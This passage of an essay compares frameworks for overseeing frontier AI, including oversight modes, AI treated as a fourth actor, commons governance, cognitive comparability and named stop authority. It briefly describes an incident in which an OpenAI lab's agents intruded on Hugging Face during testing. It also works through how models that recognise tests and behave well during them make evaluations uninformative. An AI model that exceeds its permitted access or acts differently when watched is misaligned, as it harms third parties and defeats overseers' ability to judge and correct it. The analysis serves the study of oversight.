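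The weakness of this position is that a mixture can describe almost anything. A developer, an evaluator, a government and the public form six pairs. If each pair can have any of Kooiman's three modes, there are

3^6 = 729

possible combinations. An analyst can always find one that fits after the event, as with the OpenAI review. The number of possibilities wouldn't matter if some combinations reliably worked better than others, but researchers have little evidence on that. The typologies are good enough for describing oversight of frontier AI, and the people who defend them shouldn't claim much more.

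### AI as a fourth actor

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating a subset of AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that legislators keep comparing AI to something familiar, such as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and that each comparison leads to rules that miss part of the problem. Product safety law, for example, concentrates on when a product reaches the market. The OpenAI attack gives this argument some support, because it happened during internal testing, and officials and lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's AI Act applied.

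Under the proposed practical criterion, an AI system is an actor if others must organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and can't easily bypass it. This is not a claim that AI is conscious or deserves rights. Courts and governments came to treat corporations as actors for similar reasons. A market doesn't qualify, because it has no identifiable centre that makes decisions.

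One of their examples shows a difficulty with the criterion. When a fraud detection system flags an account and the bank freezes it, the customer can't bypass the system, but the bank can adjust or replace it. The criterion therefore makes the same software an actor for the customer and a tool for the bank. A customer who wants the money back still has to deal with the bank. Similarly, Hugging Face had to respond to OpenAI's agents as it would to any intruder, while OpenAI could shut them down once it knew what they were doing. California sued OpenAI, which has money and can obey a court.

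Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues can reply that recognising a fourth actor doesn't excuse anyone else. The law of agency already divides responsibility between people and those who act for them, and scholars are extending it to AI. This reply is fair, but it suggests that existing law can handle much of the problem without a fourth actor.

The evidence for a new category consists of examples from banking, hiring, policing and navigation. These show that AI affects people's choices, which few would deny. Justifying the category would require cases that the proposed model explains correctly and a three-actor account does not. The proposals also apply only to liberal democracies with market economies, so the model can't yet cover Chinese developers.

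Adding AI also has a cost for the study of oversight. A triangle with a fourth corner would have

2^4 − 1 = 15

zones instead of seven. Yet *The Digital Gorilla* gives NGOs no corner of their own. It assigns them to people, the state or enterprises according to who funds them and whom they answer to. METR takes donations, has a contract with the European AI Office and depends on developers for access, so it could plausibly belong to any of the three. An evaluator's independence from all of them is one of the most important facts about it, and this scheme has no place for it.

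### AI as a commons

In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) proposes a new family of arrangements. He argues that writers on AI governance focus mainly on markets and states, and neglect communities that manage a shared resource under their own rules. His examples include BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model that an open scientific collaboration trained on a public supercomputer, and hospitals that train a shared model without pooling patients' records.

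The taxonomy is a grid. Its rows are five resources that a community might share: data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy. Its columns are eight features that Elinor Ostrom found in long-lasting commons, such as clear membership, monitoring, penalties that increase for repeated or serious violations, and low-cost ways to settle disputes. Each arrangement occupies some of the 40 cells.

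Commons governance isn't a new mode, because a defined community that manages a resource under its own rules is practising self-governance in Kooiman's sense. His fishing examples would also serve as examples of commons governance. The eight features are more useful than the name, because they help explain why some kinds of self-governance fail. The White House Accord has a clear membership, and its members meet to set standards. But each company hires its own auditor, and the text has no graduated penalties or procedure for settling disputes. The nuclear industry's institute did much better on monitoring and penalties.

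Garrido-Merchán uses a four-point scale to rate how well developed each cell is. He finds graduated penalties and energy governance the least developed, and calls the result "a map, not a measurement". The ratings are his own synthesis of published work, so they indicate where he sees gaps but can't confirm that those gaps cause failure.

His boldest claim is that lasting arrangements share several resources at once. A group that shares only a model, for instance, still depends on whoever controls the computing power. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure how long his ten types survive. Open-source software is also an awkward case. His table lists it as sharing only the knowledge layer, yet it is the type for which he cites a large study of which projects lasted and which their contributors abandoned.

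The commons idea has limited relevance to the main dispute over frontier AI. The leading American developers are private companies with no plan to let a community govern their models, and publishing a model's weights makes it harder to recall. The idea is more promising for overseers, who could share test software, incident records and computing power. The British AI Security Institute already publishes its evaluation tool, Inspect. With these shared resources, a small evaluator could spend its money on people who can interpret the results.

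### Overseers who can't understand what they oversee

Tony Rost, director of the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Oregon, thinks the problem is more basic than the choice of mode. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), he argues that theories of governance assume that overseers and those they oversee have roughly comparable minds. Under these theories, citizens must be able to follow the reasons for a decision, and a committee must be able to judge whether an agency did well.

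He distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools or a court order may solve the first problem, but the second would remain however open a developer was.

A legislator may not follow a central bank's economic models, but can see whether inflation met the target, question the governor and support a replacement. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. Rost argues that if the overseer can't judge performance at all, all of these checks weaken, because each depends on that ability.

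The paper tests this idea on an imaginary superintelligent AI with a limited role in government, using six requirements:

- legitimacy: people can accept the reasons for decisions;
- accountability: someone can demand an explanation and impose consequences;
- corrigibility: someone can correct or stop the system;
- non-domination: the people affected can contest decisions;
- subsidiarity: authority sits at the lowest level that can use it effectively;
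- resilience: one failure doesn't bring down the whole arrangement.

Rost finds structural failures on four of them. He thinks better institutions could deal with subsidiarity and resilience, but that legitimacy and non-domination need new theory.

An obvious objection is that a machine nobody can understand was bound to fail requirements written for human government. Rost replies that the same framework gives varied results for existing institutions. But in this paper he examines each institution on only one requirement, such as central banks on accountability and an American sentencing tool on legitimacy. That covers six of the 36 possible combinations, so it is a weak test of whether the framework can produce different results.

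*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six arrangements, mostly different from those in his first paper, as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of the six requirements. They include the sentencing tool, American medical device regulation, the British AI Security Institute and developers' voluntary commitments. The voluntary commitments fail on four requirements and are strained on the other two. Rost concludes that legitimacy and non-domination suffer most consistently as AI becomes more capable, while corrigibility and resilience depend more on how well people design the institution.

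Rost devised the framework and did all the rating himself, and he invites others to repeat it. The pattern is fragile. If we leave out nuclear inspection, which he includes only as an analogy, legitimacy and non-domination are each strained or failing in four of the five remaining cases, and resilience in three. But he admits that he could reasonably have rated the resilience of the EU's AI Act "strained" instead of "adequate", which would bring resilience to four as well.

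The most capable models in the sample also came under the weakest rules, so Rost acknowledges that he can't tell whether capability or weak rules caused the failures. Some of his ratings are also out of date. He rated voluntary commitments lower because they had no outside verification, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside evaluators access.

His best evidence is that models can often recognise a test, with accuracy approaching 80% in research he cites. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, and a test catches 60% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. A model that passes has about a 0.4% chance of being dangerous. But if dangerous models recognise 80% of tests and behave well during them, the test catches only 12% of dangerous models, and a model that passes has about a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, close to the 1% chance before testing.

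This problem affects an embedded evaluator, a state institute and a rival developer alike, so it limits every mode without creating a new one. Some oversight is still possible. Officials can count chips and measure electricity use without understanding a model's reasoning, although they can learn little from these measurements about what the model will do. A regulator can also order a shutdown without understanding the system, as Rost points out, but it is harder to know when to do so.

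### A named person who can stop the system

*Who Can Say No?*, by three Rosenbackes and the public health scholar Martin McKee, defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and stop the system while stopping can still help. Those people must also answer for failing to act. In principle they could be a company's safety officer, a state inspector or an outside evaluator, so the requirement applies across the modes.

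Under one proposal, each important decision would have a named owner and a written record of any challenge. An independent supervisor inside each developer would be able to halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability. Developers would also publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. These times may show that a developer is starting new systems before it has dealt with problems in the previous one, but they don't measure safety, since a long review can be a bad one.

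A developer could publish its records and times without waiting for anyone. The supervisor's power to stop a release would need a contract and, eventually, a law. To protect companies that sign first, the contract would take effect only after a set number had signed. In the pacing game, this removes the fear of slowing down alone. If all six developers had to sign, none could gain by racing while the other five slowed down, but if five signatures were enough, the sixth would again be tempted to stay out.

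The paper supports its advice with fifty older mechanisms, from the Roman veto to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. It reports that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. The appendix doesn't test this claim, because it has no column for who started a mechanism or whether others had to agree. It tags each mechanism with the paper's own questions and measures, and the paper mentions no second coder. By a count of those tags, 14 mechanisms concern who inside an organisation can say no, 13 concern outside checks, ten concern time to check, eight support the whole argument and five explain why answers must be public.

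Several of the listed examples fit the claim badly. The United States and the Soviet Union had to agree on missile inspections, and banking supervisors from many countries negotiated the Basel capital rules. Legislatures imposed other rules, including those on vehicle recalls and company prospectuses, on businesses that might never have volunteered. A parliament acting alone does count as one party, but its example gives little reason to expect a developer to restrain itself. The list also omits voluntary rules that people tried and abandoned. The examples are best read as illustrative, as the paper describes them. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

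The OpenAI incident supports part of the paper's argument, since no outsider could order a stop. But OpenAI's own staff could have stopped the tests and didn't, because they hadn't grasped the danger. Naming the person responsible might have made that person more careful, but it wouldn't have given them the knowledge they lacked. The Swiss bank Credit Suisse, an example the paper itself includes, is another warning. Its regulator had broad powers and had worried about the bank for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

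A supervisor with a contractual power to stop a release would be the strongest candidate for a new mode. The label "co-governance" would omit that one party can command the other, while "hierarchical governance" would omit that the command comes from a private body and that the developer agreed to it and might withdraw. But the combination is familiar from large engineering contracts. In the 1980s the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe described how these let a client give orders to an independent contractor, much as a manager would. Powell's categories of market and hierarchy can together describe the supervisor, as long as the analyst also records how easily the developer can leave.

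### Disputes about words and disputes about institutions

A dispute is verbal if both sides would write the same rules. The dispute over whether METR's work at Anthropic is self-governance or co-governance is mostly verbal, since the label does not affect METR's access or its right to publish. The same is true of whether the commons is a separate family or a type of self-governance. The dispute over whether AI counts as an actor is also partly verbal, as long as everyone agrees that companies remain responsible for what their systems do. It would become substantive if a developer argued that its AI was an actor to avoid paying for damage.

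The outcome of other disagreements would change who holds power. Anthropic could keep the right to dismiss its evaluator or give that right to an independent body. A supervisor could have the power to stop work or only to give an opinion. An alert from an AI monitor could halt a test by default or only after a person agrees. Two people who both favour "co-governance" could disagree on all of these.

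The typologies can also obscure a dispute by grouping different companies together. The triangle puts the developer that trains a model, the hospital that uses it and the commercial auditor that checks it in the same corner, as firms. *Final Authority in AI Governance* argues that the organisation using a model should have final authority over its actions there, and compares this arrangement with control by the developer on six criteria. Several of them, such as sensitivity to context and avoiding concentrated power, favour the organisation using the model, while the ability to see frontier risks favours the developer. Someone who cares mainly about biological weapons could weigh the same criteria differently and reach the opposite conclusion.

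Rost and defenders of the existing typologies disagree about whether people with good tools can still tell a safe model from a dangerous one. If this is still possible, the choice between an embedded evaluator, a state institute and a licensed regulator matters a great deal. Otherwise, all three may approve the same dangerous model. Researchers could test this by hiding known faults in models and measuring how often different kinds of overseer find them, including when the model can detect that it is being tested.
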